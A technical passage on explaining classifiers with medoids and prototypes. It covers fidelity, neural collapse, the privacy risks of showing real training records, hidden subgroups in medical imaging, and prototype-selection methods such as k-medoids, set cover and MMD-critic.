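The two boundaries coincide only if $w_A - w_B$ is a multiple of $a - b$ and the constants are in the same proportion. Ordinary training doesn't enforce either condition. If the embeddings come from an earlier layer, the boundaries will usually also differ in shape, because the remaining layers can bend the network's boundary while the rule's boundary stays flat.

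In a small example, the medoids are $a = (2, 0)$ for class A and $b = (0, 0)$ for class B, and the network outputs A when $h_1 + 2h_2$ exceeds 1. The nearest-medoid rule picks A when $4h_1 > 4$, or $h_1 > 1$. The network classifies both medoids correctly, since $h_1 + 2h_2$ is 2 for A's medoid and 0 for B's. The input $(0.5, 1)$ is about 1.80 from A's medoid and 1.12 from B's, so the rule picks B, but the network computes 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 and outputs A. An explanation of this decision would present A's medoid as the typical case, although the input is closer to B's.

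The network and the medoid comparison disagree because both medoids have 0 as their second coordinate. Raising $h_2$ adds the same amount to both squared distances, so it has no effect on the comparison, but the network gives $h_2$ twice the weight of $h_1$. The comparison leaves out any feature on which the two medoids match, even if the network relies heavily on it.

How often the network and the rule disagree depends on where the inputs lie. Their boundaries cross at $(1, 0)$, halfway between the medoids, at an angle of 63 degrees. If the inputs lay evenly in all directions around that point, the two would disagree on 35 per cent of them. But the network's boundary is about 0.45 from each medoid and the rule's is 1 away, so if every input lay within 0.4 of the medoid of its class, the two would agree on all of them. The comparison is reliable when classes are tight and well separated,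 and is most likely to fail for inputs far from both medoids, which are often the ones people ask about.

### Measuring fidelity

Since agreement depends on the inputs, somebody has to measure it. The usual measure is fidelity, the share of inputs for which the simplified explanation gives the same output as the network. For the network $f$, the nearest-medoid rule $m$ and $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

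$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,m(x_i) = f(x_i)\,],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 if they differ. As *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) points out, fidelity matters more than accuracy when the aim is to approximate a model. A nearest-medoid rule that corrected some of the network's errors would be the better classifier and the worse explanation.

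Fidelity should be measured on inputs that the network did not train on, because its embeddings can separate the classes much more cleanly for training examples than for new ones. These inputs don't need labels, since fidelity compares the rule's output with the network's output, not with the true label. The result should be compared with a baseline, because if the network gives 90 per cent of inputs the same label, a rule that always outputs that label has a fidelity of 0.90 but explains nothing.

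Karolczak and Stefanowski measured fidelity this way for random forests on six data sets. They based distance on similarity within the forest and chose prototypes with three algorithms. When prototype selection did not use feature importance, fidelity ranged from 0.76 on wine data to 1.00 on breast cancer data. They tuned the settings to maximise fidelity on the same test set, so these figures are probably somewhat too high. They suggest using distances in the last hidden layer for neural networks, but did not test this.

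An overall figure can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 held-out inputs, with these invented results:

| | Network correct | Network wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Nearest-medoid rule agrees | 931 | 20 | 951 |
| Fidelity | 98% | 40% | 95% |

The overall fidelity of 95 per cent comes almost entirely from the correct predictions. When the network is wrong, the comparison supports its answer only 40 per cent of the time. A network with 95 per cent accuracy could have a fidelity of 95 per cent even if the rule disagreed with it on every error. So one should report fidelity separately for correct and wrong predictions, which requires labels, and test enough inputs to include a reasonable number of errors. With only 50 wrong predictions, the margin of error on the 40 per cent is roughly 14 percentage points.

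Low fidelity on errors can be useful. In the table, the network and the rule disagree on 49 inputs, and the network is wrong on 30 of these (61 per cent), compared with 5 per cent of all inputs. A disagreement would therefore be a good reason to have a person check the decision. But if fidelity on errors is high, the medoid comparison will make most of the network's mistakes look justified.

Even perfect fidelity concerns only the labels. The rule and the network may reach the same label through different features.

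### Neural collapse

There is a reason to expect high fidelity from some networks. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three standard kinds of image network on seven data sets and continued long after the networks classified practically all their training images correctly. In this late phase they observed four trends, which they called neural collapse:

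1. In the last hidden layer, the embeddings of each class gather ever more tightly around the class mean.
2. The class means become equally distant from the overall mean and spread out at equal angles, as wide as possible.
3. The last layer's weights for each class become proportional to the difference between the class mean and the overall mean.
4. The network's decisions approach those of a rule that picks the class with the nearest mean.

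The fourth trend follows from the second and third. If $\mu_c$ is the mean of class $c$ and $\mu_G$ the overall mean, then

$$\|h-\mu_c\|^2 = \|h-\mu_G\|^2 - 2\,(h-\mu_G)\cdot(\mu_c-\mu_G) + \|\mu_c-\mu_G\|^2.$$

The first term on the right is the same for every class, and so is the last when all the class means are equally distant from the overall mean. The class with the nearest mean is then the one with the largest product in the middle term. If the weights are proportional to $\mu_c - \mu_G$ and the constants match them, the network's scores rank the classes in the same order as this product, so the network predicts the class with the nearest mean.

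This argument holds for any embedding $h$, even one far from every class mean, so a network could follow the nearest-mean rule on new images even if their embeddings are widely scattered. Papyan and colleagues found that the share of test images on which the network and the nearest-mean rule disagreed fell towards zero during training. One of their networks misclassified about 11 per cent of the CIFAR10 test images. If its disagreement with the rule fell to 1 per cent, the rule would give the same wrong label to at least nine-tenths of those misclassified images.

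Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that the embeddings of new images do not gather at the class means. In every combination of network and data set they tested, the test images remained much more scattered than the training images. This doesn't contradict the earlier result of Papyan and colleagues, who measured the agreement of decisions rather than the spread of the embeddings. In a medoid explanation, an ordinary new "7" may therefore be further from its medoid than nearly all the training sevens, so its distance should be judged against the distances of held-out sevens.

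Collapse also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained small image networks more than 3,900 times, using several optimisers. Networks trained with SGD or Adam, two common optimisers, approached collapse, but those trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam that shrinks the weights in a separate step, did not. In one comparison on pictures of clothing, the mismatch between the weights and the class means ended at 0.29 with Adam and 0.78 with AdamW, although the spread within classes fell by at least 97 per cent in both cases. So a network can pack the training examples of each class tightly together even when its weights don't point in the same directions as the class means. Its predictions would then match the nearest-mean rule close to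 the means, but might not further out, where new inputs often lie.

The tendency partly appears even without full collapse. In *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022) compared the network's output with the nearest class mean at each layer. The two disagreed less in deeper layers, both in image networks and in the language model BERT, which they trained with AdamW. This is another reason to take the medoids from the last hidden layer. But *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists noise-free labels and training beyond zero error among the conditions for collapse, and many networks don't meet them. Hui and colleagues note, for instance, that very large models often go through their training data less than once, which is too little to fit it exactly. Neural collapse therefore gives some reason to hope for high fidelity, but the fidelity still has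 to be measured.

All these results concern means, and in an embedding with many dimensions a medoid can lie far from the mean unless the class has collapsed completely. Using medoids therefore shifts the rule's boundary. Measuring fidelity once with means and once with medoids shows how much fidelity is lost. If the loss is large, it makes sense to report distances to the class means and use the medoids only as illustrations. The comparison matches the network best under complete collapse, but then all the sevens have almost the same embedding, so the choice of medoid is nearly arbitrary and its image is least informative about what is typical of the class.

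### Showing a real person's record

In medicine or banking, the medoid may be a real person's record, and the explanation shows it to everyone who receives that label. Nearest-neighbour explanations expose more people's records but show each one to fewer viewers.

*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of 57 studies, describes several attacks that are relevant here. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a person's record was in the training set, which may be sensitive if the training set consists of patients with a particular disease. The attacker normally has to infer this from small clues in the model's behaviour, but an explanation that contains actual training records reveals that those records were in the set. In one form of model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct a representative record of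 a class, and a medoid explanation already contains one. Even if the name is removed, an attacker can link the remaining details with another source. For example, someone who knows a neighbour's age, occupation and date of admission may recognise the record and learn the diagnosis. Karolczak and Stefanowski consider whole real records a severe privacy risk for these reasons.

Limiting how many questions each user may ask doesn't solve the problem, since one question is enough to see the medoid. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, make a similar point about simplified models that an operator releases to explain a classifier, which remain exposed whatever limits apply to later queries. Reporting the distances and withholding the picture doesn't fully help either. Anyone who suspects that a particular record is the medoid can submit it, and a distance of zero would practically confirm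 it.

Switching to another type of explanation may reduce the risk without removing it. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) showed that explanations computed from a network's gradients, such as many saliency maps, can also leak significant information about who was in the training set. Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of such attacks and concluded that no type of explanation is unsafe in every setting, and that no defence works in every setting.

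The main proposal is to show a synthetic example instead of a real one. Karolczak and Stefanowski want synthetic prototypes to satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect what a method $M$ releases. For any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record, and any set $S$ of possible outputs, it requires

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S),$$

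where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. Releasing the exact medoid breaks this limit for every $\varepsilon$. If nobody else has an identical record, the method outputs the medoid's record with probability 1 when it is in the data and with probability 0 when it is not.

A synthetic medoid loses the advantage of being a real case. Some evidence about this drawback comes from counterfactual explanations, which show a similar case that received a different label. According to *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, synthetic counterfactuals resist attacks better than real ones, but are less plausible and affect how long the explanations take to produce. *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) requires an altered medical image to protect the patient's privacy, remain intelligible, and preserve the evidence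 that made the case worth showing. Preserving that evidence is difficult because a generator that blurs identifying details may also blur the lesion.

One can check a synthetic medoid by running it through the network to see whether it gets the right label and lies as close to the rest of the class as the real medoid does. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis offer a more detailed check for medical images. They build prototypes and rules from real images only, then apply them to a synthetic image to find which kinds of real tissue the generator exaggerates or fails to reproduce. These checks also use the private data, so a strict privacy guarantee must account for them.

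If some people have agreed to the use of their records in explanations, a simpler option is to search only those records for the one with the smallest total distance to the whole class. Because near-ties are common, that record will often be almost as central as the true medoid.

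## What a single central example hides

Outliers hardly affect a medoid. That is a good reason to prefer it to the mean, but it also means a viewer cannot learn from the medoid that outliers exist. In the nine-example class, moving the two strays from 20 and 22 to 200 and 220 raises the mean from 7 to 49 and leaves the medoid at 4. A viewer who saw only the mean would at least notice that something had changed, but one who saw only the medoid would not.

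A medoid can leave out much more of a class than two strays. Suppose a class consists of two tight groups, with $n_A$ and $n_B$ members, a distance $L$ apart. A candidate in group A is close to the rest of its group, so its total distance to the class is roughly $n_B L$. For a candidate in group B, the total is roughly $n_A L$. The medoid therefore comes from the larger group, however far apart the groups are and whether the split is 95 to 5 or 51 to 49. In a 51 to 49 split, showing only the medoid leaves out almost half of the class.

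With three groups, the medoid can even come from the smallest. If 45 examples are at 0, ten at 10 and 45 at 20, a candidate in the middle has a total distance of 45 × 10 + 45 × 10 = 900, and a candidate at either end has 10 × 10 + 45 × 20 = 1,000. The medoid is then one of the ten in the middle, and the viewer mistakes a rare in-between form for the typical one.

Coverage, the share of a class that lies within a stated distance of at least one prototype, measures how much a medoid leaves out. In the nine-example class, a radius of 4 around the medoid covers seven examples, or 78 per cent. The other two are atypical examples, meaning members of the class that lie far from its prototypes in the chosen embedding. The harm done by leaving them out depends on what they are, which coverage does not measure.

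### The kinds of case that disappear

Some examples in a class belong to a minority subgroup, a small cluster of similar examples. *MAPA* (Zhang and Kubo, 2026) used a collection of chest scans in which 171 test scans showed COVID-19. Of these, 137 were in the mildest of four severity grades and only 11 were in the two most severe. The medoid of this class is probably a mild case, so a doctor who judged the classifier by that scan would learn nothing about how the classifier handles badly damaged lungs.

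Other atypical examples are valid members of their class but too rare to form a cluster. *SAMOSA* (Kim, Khanna and Agiollo, 2025) gives the example of the "ship" class in CIFAR10, which has plenty of ferries and a few kayaks. A user shown a ferry as the medoid cannot tell whether the network would recognise a kayak, or even that the training labels count a kayak as a ship.

The medoid of the "7" class does not show mislabelled examples, such as a "1" labelled as a "7". This helps someone who wants to see a typical "7", but it is a drawback for someone checking the quality of the data, because a class can contain many wrong labels and still have a correctly labelled medoid.

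A single central example also hides the examples near the boundary with another class, so the user can't see where the class ends. Kim and colleagues trained two networks with different optimisers and treated an image as atypical when the networks' outputs disagreed. In the middle of training, these images lay mostly along the borders between classes in a two-dimensional map of the embedding. Such maps distort distances, so this is only suggestive. Kim and colleagues also observed that networks often misclassify atypical images with high confidence, and the user can't detect those errors from the confidence score either.

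A single medoid is most misleading when the network classifies examples by a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the data but has nothing to do with what the label means. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* describes a set of eye photographs in which every image of diabetic retinopathy came from a collection 1,024 pixels wide, and every image of the six other classes came from collections 512 pixels wide. A rule based only on width sorted 11,221 of the 11,223 images correctly. A network trained on these photographs could rely on traces of their origin, such as slight differences in sharpness. Its medoid for retinopathy would still be an ordinary photograph of a diseased eye, which would wrongly reassure a specialist.

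These kinds overlap. A kayak can lie near the boundary with another class, and a minority subgroup may consist of exactly the examples that lack a shortcut.

### Hidden subgroups in medical images

Medicine has some of the best evidence that the cases a central example leaves out matter. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use the term hidden stratification for unrecognised subgroups within a class that may affect a model's performance. They took a network that detects hip fractures in X-rays and had a radiologist sort the fractures by location and appearance. The network found 98.1 per cent of all 643 fractures and 99.7 per cent of the most common type, but only 90 per cent of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6 per cent of the total but about three in ten of those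 the network missed. The medoid of the fracture class would most likely show an obvious break, which this network almost never misses.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' most worrying case is pneumothorax, in which air around a lung makes it collapse. A radiologist reviewing the errors of a chest X-ray network noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers then measured the network's AUC separately for cases with and without drains. AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to a random image without it, so an AUC of 0.5 is chance.

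| Condition and subgroup | AUC |
|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, all cases | 0.87 |
| Pneumothorax with a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Pneumothorax without a chest drain | 0.77 |
| Abnormal bone or joint, all cases | 0.91 |
| Abnormal, with metal hardware | 0.98 |
| Abnormal, with degenerative joint disease | 0.76 |

Patients who had a chest drain had already received treatment, and those without one were in danger. Since 80 per cent of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the medoid would probably have one too. The image would then show the shortcut, but a lay viewer would take the tube for a normal part of the picture. Even a radiologist could not tell from one image whether the network's answer depended on the drain.

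The results for bones and joints show that a subgroup with poor results can also be large. Degenerative disease was present in 43 per cent of the abnormal images, more than fractures or hardware. One likely cause of the poor result is bad labelling, since the original labels marked only 60 per cent of the images with degenerative disease as abnormal. The other 40 per cent were in the "normal" class, so they did not contribute to the abnormal medoid.

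### Rare examples that a network memorises

Outside medicine, one might suspect that atypical examples are mostly noise that a network could do without. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this by measuring how much the network's answer on each training example depends on having seen that example. For example $i$, with image $x_i$ and label $y_i$ in training set $S$, the memorisation score is

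$$\text{mem}(i) = P_{h \text{ trained on } S}[h(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; P_{h \text{ trained on } S \setminus i}[h(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $S \setminus i$ is the training set without that example. An ordinary "7" scores close to 0, because the network gets it right either way. A bizarre "7" that the network gets right only after training on it scores close to 1.

Retraining without each example in turn would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70 per cent of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For each photograph, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. They did the same with 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

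About 32 per cent of the ImageNet examples had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them from the training set lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. So the memorised examples contributed more to accuracy than a random selection, most of which was probably redundant.

On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang also found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image made the network substantially more likely to classify a particular test image correctly. The pairs involved 888 test images, and for 774 of them only one training image had this effect. When they removed the training images in these pairs, accuracy on those 888 test images fell from 72 to 45 per cent, and overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 73.5 per cent. Some pairs are near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which makes the effect look more impressive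 than it is. They found that this was nearly always so for the strongest influences, but more than 80 per cent of the pairs were weaker, and most of those were different photographs that looked very alike. One odd picture of a bee can therefore decide whether the network recognises another odd bee, even though deleting it would probably leave the medoid of "bee" unchanged.

The high-scoring images were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled ones. In the theory that Feldman and Zhang were testing, a useful rare example can be statistically indistinguishable from a wrong label, because no other training example supports either one. If that is right, no automatic filter can reliably remove the errors and keep the rare examples, so somebody has to look at the images.

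Distance from the medoid can miss atypical training images. In their last experiment, Feldman and Zhang took the last-hidden-layer embeddings of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only the final layer on random subsets of the training images. Only 38 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. They conclude that the network had already placed the memorised images close to the rest of their class before the final layer. A training image can therefore look very strange to a person, be classified correctly only because the network memorised it, and still lie near the medoid. Held-out images are a better place to look for atypical cases because the network has had no chance to memorise them.

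Memorisation played a much smaller role on MNIST's handwritten digits, where each class has many examples that vary little. Medoids will therefore look more adequate in a demonstration on digits than they would be for photographs or medical scans.

### Searching for subgroups where a classifier fails

If a medoid cannot reveal a failing subgroup, some other method has to find it. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines a classifier as failing systematically on an attribute if, within a class, its error rate is much higher for examples with the attribute than for those without it. The usual check uses recorded attributes such as age and sex, and can miss the worst failures.

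In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) compared grouping chest X-rays by recorded attributes with clustering them automatically. They trained a network to detect an enlarged heart, then sorted about 22,000 test images into 15 clusters, using both the network's outputs and embeddings from a separate general-purpose image model. The network was around 90 per cent accurate on most clusters, but below 60 per cent on some. None of the 20 recorded attributes, which included age, sex and other diseases, revealed a group with accuracy that low.

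Bissoto and colleagues found a cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant skin lesions on which the network's accuracy was 5 per cent, so it must have got at least 680 of the benign ones wrong. This is less dramatic than it looks, because the clustering relied heavily on the network's own outputs and so tended to group lesions that the network had called malignant. When nearly all lesions are benign, most of such a group will be false alarms. The chest X-ray result is better evidence of a hidden subgroup, although it came from the same method.

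Hospitals often lack even the standard records. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates attributes such as age group and image quality from the image itself, after calibration on a small set with complete records. In a test on seven types of skin lesion, one existing training method reached an average accuracy of 71.9 per cent across the types, but only 39.1 per cent in its worst group. Adding the estimated attributes raised accuracy in the worst group to 49.4 per cent. But with another method on chest X-rays, adding them lowered accuracy in the worst group from 77.7 to 74.5 per cent.

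Clustering the embeddings alone is a weak way to find failures. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on data sets with known failing groups, such as land birds photographed over water. They took the ten most representative members of the best-matching cluster and counted how many belonged to the known group. For k-means, a standard clustering method, the share was between 5 and 21 per cent. Their own method scored between 78 and 100 per cent, but it has a considerable advantage because it clusters only misclassified examples. It also needs a network that first predicts concepts such as "blonde hair" and then derives the label from them.

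That design also let Konforti and colleagues see why the network fails on some groups. In some of them it recognised every concept correctly and still gave the wrong label, typically because the combination of concepts was rare in training. In a set of face photographs, one such group was men with blonde hair and without a big nose. About 1.5 per cent of the men had this combination, compared with about 22 per cent of the women. Each feature was common enough on its own that a collection of typical examples could show all of them and still miss the combination.

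Some failures may not be visible in the network's embedding. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that training makes a network insensitive to differences in how an image was taken, so its embeddings tend to suppress these differences even when they cause errors. They described each X-ray by how much of its signal lies in coarse shapes and how much in fine detail, and grouped these descriptions with k-medoids. The network's AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and mix of labels, sometimes almost twice as much. Part of this may reflect differences between the four collections they pooled, although performance also varied between groups within a single collection. Neither a medoid computed from embeddings nor the distances from it would help find a failure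 of this kind.

None of these methods is guaranteed to find every subgroup. Zhang et al. (2025), in *GH-ESD*, note that the usual tests rely mainly on simplified false correlations, such as the one between the birds and their backgrounds. A method that finds these correlations could still miss a subgroup that nobody has thought of.

### When leaving things out is reasonable

Defenders of central examples can argue that every summary leaves things out and that a newcomer needs the typical cases first. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, cite psychological findings that people learn and remember typical items faster. For someone who has never seen the "ship" class, a ferry is a more useful example than a kayak. Karolczak and Stefanowski add that many prototypes can be more than people can hold in working memory. They see prototypes as a quick first check, with more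 demanding methods available if needed.

This is a good defence of the medoid as an introduction. It works best when the class has one main cluster and the viewer knows how much of the class the picture represents. The postal digits come fairly close to having one main cluster per class, apart from variants such as the crossed "7".

This defence is much weaker when somebody uses the medoid to decide whether to trust the model. A quick check only reveals a problem if the example looks wrong, and the medoid of the retinopathy class would look right. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also point out that serious disease is generally less common than mild disease. The medical cases that a central example leaves out are therefore often the ones that matter most. A hospital choosing a system needs to know about these cases before using it, whereas a newcomer can learn about them later.

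### Signs that a medoid is misleading

Low coverage is the most direct sign. For a class with $n$ examples, medoid $m$ and radius $r$,

$$\text{coverage}(r) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,d(x_i, m) \le r\,].$$

Coverage depends on the radius. In the nine-example class, it is 78 per cent at a radius of 4 and 100 per cent at 18. There is no accepted standard, and Karolczak and Stefanowski describe formal measures of coverage as still in their infancy.

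One defensible radius is $D/2$, where $D$ is the distance from the class's medoid to the nearest medoid of another class. By the triangle inequality, an example closer than $D/2$ to its own medoid must be more than $D/2$ from every other medoid, so the nearest-medoid rule assigns it to the right class. Coverage at this radius is therefore a lower bound on the fraction of the class that the rule classifies correctly.

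A class can have high coverage at that radius and still contain distinct groups. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR10 into five, one of which contained both airplanes and dogs, and trained a network on the five labels until its last-layer embeddings had collapsed into five tight clusters. Almost any radius based on the distance between classes would have given the class of airplanes and dogs a coverage close to 100 per cent, whether its medoid was an airplane or a dog. Yet each cluster contained two smaller ones. When Yang and colleagues separated these and trained a simple classifier on them, it distinguished the original ten classes with 93 per cent accuracy on new images. Hanawa and colleagues had less success in recovering merged classes from the last layer, so recovering them probably depends on the network and the method.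 Even so, it is worth comparing the distances within a collapsed class with each other rather than with the distances between classes.

A long tail in the distances from the medoid suggests that it represents some examples poorly, and checking for one doesn't require choosing a radius. In the nine-example class, the furthest example is at nine times the median distance from the medoid. With the strays at 200 and 220, it is at 108 times the median distance. For a real class, the 99th percentile is more informative than the maximum, which may come from a single corrupted file. Distances tend to be similar in an embedding with many dimensions, so even a small tail is worth checking.

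To check for several clusters, one can run k-medoids on the class with two medoids and see how much the total distance falls. For the nine examples, it falls from 47 to 14 (70 per cent), with medoids at 3 and 20. But a second medoid can reduce the total even when there are no clusters. For the seven evenly spaced examples from 0 to 6, it cuts the total from 12 to 6. The fall is therefore meaningful only when compared with the fall for a class of similar size and spread that has no clusters.

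Another check is to sort a class's labelled, held-out examples by their distance from the medoid, divide them into perhaps five equal groups, and compute the error rate in each. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did something very similar with a measure of atypicality based on distance from the class means in the last hidden layer, adjusted for how widely the embeddings spread in each direction. Accuracy fell steadily from the most typical group to the most atypical. Among predictions with similar confidence, the network was also more overconfident about the atypical ones. If the error rate rises with distance from the medoid, the medoid comes from the part of the class where the network does best, and a user who judges by it will overrate the network. The rise isn't inevitable. When Halimi and colleagues pooled the X-rays that fitted none of their larger groups, the network often did worse on them,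 but in a few cases it did better.

A network can do well on all four checks even if it relies on a shortcut throughout a class. If every retinopathy photograph, including the held-out ones, comes from the same collection, the class can have high coverage, a short tail, a single cluster and hardly any errors at any distance. Detecting the problem then requires photographs from another collection.

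## Adding more prototypes and atypical examples

If a single medoid leaves out too much of a class, the obvious remedy is to show more examples. A useful method has to choose them as a set, so that each represents members that the others do not. Adding only the next most central examples may not help. In the nine-example class, the examples at 3, 4 and 5 have the smallest total distances, and a viewer who saw all three would still know nothing about the strays at 20 and 22.

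People seem to choose examples this way themselves. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) compared the examples participants picked to represent a category with those picked by several rules applied to neural network embeddings. A rule that picked examples to jointly summarise the category came close to the participants' choices in variety and fairly close in typicality.

### Several medoids per class

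The simplest method of this kind is k-medoids with more than one medoid. For a class $X_c$, it looks for the set $M$ of $k$ members that minimises

$$\sum_{x \in X_c} \min_{m \in M} d(x, m),$$

so each example counts only its distance to the nearest medoid.

The usual algorithm, Partitioning Around Medoids, first adds medoids one at a time, each time choosing the example that lowers the total most. It then tries swapping each medoid for every non-medoid example and makes the best swap, repeating until no swap lowers the total. In the nine-example class, it starts with the medoid at 4 and a total of 47. Adding 20 lowers the total to 15 (22 would do equally well). Swapping 4 for 3 then lowers it to 14, because 3 is the centre of the main group once the strays have their own medoid.

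A second medoid doesn't always go to the group the first one missed. Suppose a class has 1,000 examples spread evenly between 0 and 6, and ten more at 20. A second medoid at 20 would reduce the total distance by about 170. Splitting the main group between medoids at 1.5 and 4.5 would reduce it by about 765, so k-medoids splits the group. The ten examples at 20 get a medoid only when $k$ reaches four. If these are the patients with the most severe form of a disease, a viewer could see three medoids without learning that such patients exist.

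### Covering a class within a fixed radius

With k-medoids, somebody also has to decide how many medoids each class gets. Bien and Tibshirani fix a radius $\varepsilon$ instead, and the numbers follow from it. A prototype covers every example closer to it than $\varepsilon$. Their method minimises

$$\sum_i \xi_i + \sum_i \eta_i + \lambda\,|P|.$$

Here $\xi_i$ is 1 if no prototype of example $i$'s own class covers it, and 0 otherwise. $\eta_i$ is the number of prototypes of other classes that cover the example, and $|P|$ is the total number of prototypes. They generally set $\lambda$ to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The penalty for each prototype is then so small that it matters only when choosing between solutions that are otherwise equally good.

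Finding the best solution is NP-hard, so in practice an exact search takes too long on large data sets. Bien and Tibshirani prefer a greedy algorithm, which always takes the best next step and never undoes one. It scores each candidate by counting the members of the class that the candidate would newly cover, then subtracting the penalty $\lambda$ and the number of examples of other classes within the radius. It adds the highest-scoring candidate and repeats until no score is above zero.

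With a radius of 3.5, the example at 3 covers the whole main group of the nine-example class, so the algorithm picks it first. It then picks 20 or 22, either of which covers both strays. Suppose that another class has examples at 21 and 23. A prototype at 20 or 22 would then cover two examples of the right class and two of the wrong one, so its result is $-\lambda$ and the algorithm stops without adding it. By design, the method leaves out examples that lie among another class. This makes the prototypes clearer, but it removes borderline cases that someone checking a classifier may want to see.

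The greedy algorithm can also use more prototypes than necessary, depending on how it breaks ties. With a radius of 2.5, the examples at 2, 3 and 4 each cover five members. If the algorithm starts with 2, it needs three prototypes to cover the class, but if it starts with 3, it needs four, because 0 and 6 remain uncovered and are too far apart to share a prototype.

On the postal digits, the most accurate solution had 3,372 prototypes. A classifier that gave each test image the class of its nearest prototype had an error rate of 2.49 per cent, against 3.09 per cent when it used all 7,291 training images. The method kept only seven of the 1,005 ones, but 493 of the 1,194 zeros and 661 of the 731 twos. People write a "1" in much the same way, and the average distance between two ones was less than half that for any other digit. Since the radius is the same everywhere, the number of prototypes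 shows how varied a class is. Some related methods let the radius grow until it reaches another class. Bien and Tibshirani think this is worse for interpretation, because one prototype can then represent a large, varied region.

No one can look through 3,372 images, and most of them explain little, since every prototype after the first 458 covered only itself. For display, Bien and Tibshirani used the first 88, or chose a larger radius that gave about 100. Seldon's *ProtoSelect*, a software version of the method, picks the radius that makes the nearest-prototype classifier most accurate. That radius may produce far too many prototypes for a person to view, as it did with the digits, so it is better to choose the radius with a viewer in mind. The software also ignores the candidates' own labels, so an image labelled "1" can become a prototype of "7".

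### Prototypes and criticisms with MMD-critic

K-medoids and set cover don't identify the examples that their prototypes represent badly. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) proposed showing these examples too, and called them criticisms. Their method, MMD-critic, uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two collections of examples differ. It first picks prototypes that match the data as closely as possible by this measure, then looks for places where the prototypes and the data still differ.

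The method needs a kernel, a function $k(x, y)$ that gives the similarity of two examples. A common choice falls from 1 for identical examples towards 0 for distant ones. For a set of prototypes $S$ from $n$ examples, the score to maximise is

$$J(S) = \frac{2}{n|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \in S} k(x_i, x_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} k(x_i, x_j).$$

The first term measures relevance, which is how similar the prototypes are to the data. The second measures redundancy, which is how similar the prototypes are to each other. A greedy search repeatedly adds the prototype that raises the score most, until it reaches the number the user chose.

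For the nine examples, let $k = e^{-d^2/8}$, where $d$ is the distance between two examples. This gives 0.88 for examples one unit apart and almost 0 for those 14 or more apart. With a single prototype, the redundancy term is constant, so the method picks the example with the greatest total similarity to the class. That example is 3 rather than the medoid, 4, because the strays are too far away to affect the total. For the second prototype, 4 would add more relevance than 20, but it is so similar to 3 that its score would be only 0.07, compared with 0.19 for 20. So the method chooses 3 and 20 (or 22, which ties with 20), as k-medoids did.

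To find criticisms, MMD-critic uses the witness function, which compares an example's average similarity to the data with its average similarity to the prototypes:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} k(x, x_j).$$

A positive value means that the prototypes under-represent this part of the data, and a negative value means that they over-represent it. The method picks the set of criticisms $C$ that maximises

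$$\sum_{x \in C} |f(x)| + \log\det K_C,$$

where $K_C$ is the table of similarities between the criticisms. The second term keeps them diverse. For two criticisms with similarity $s$, it is $\log(1 - s^2)$, which is 0 if they have nothing in common and falls without limit as they become identical.

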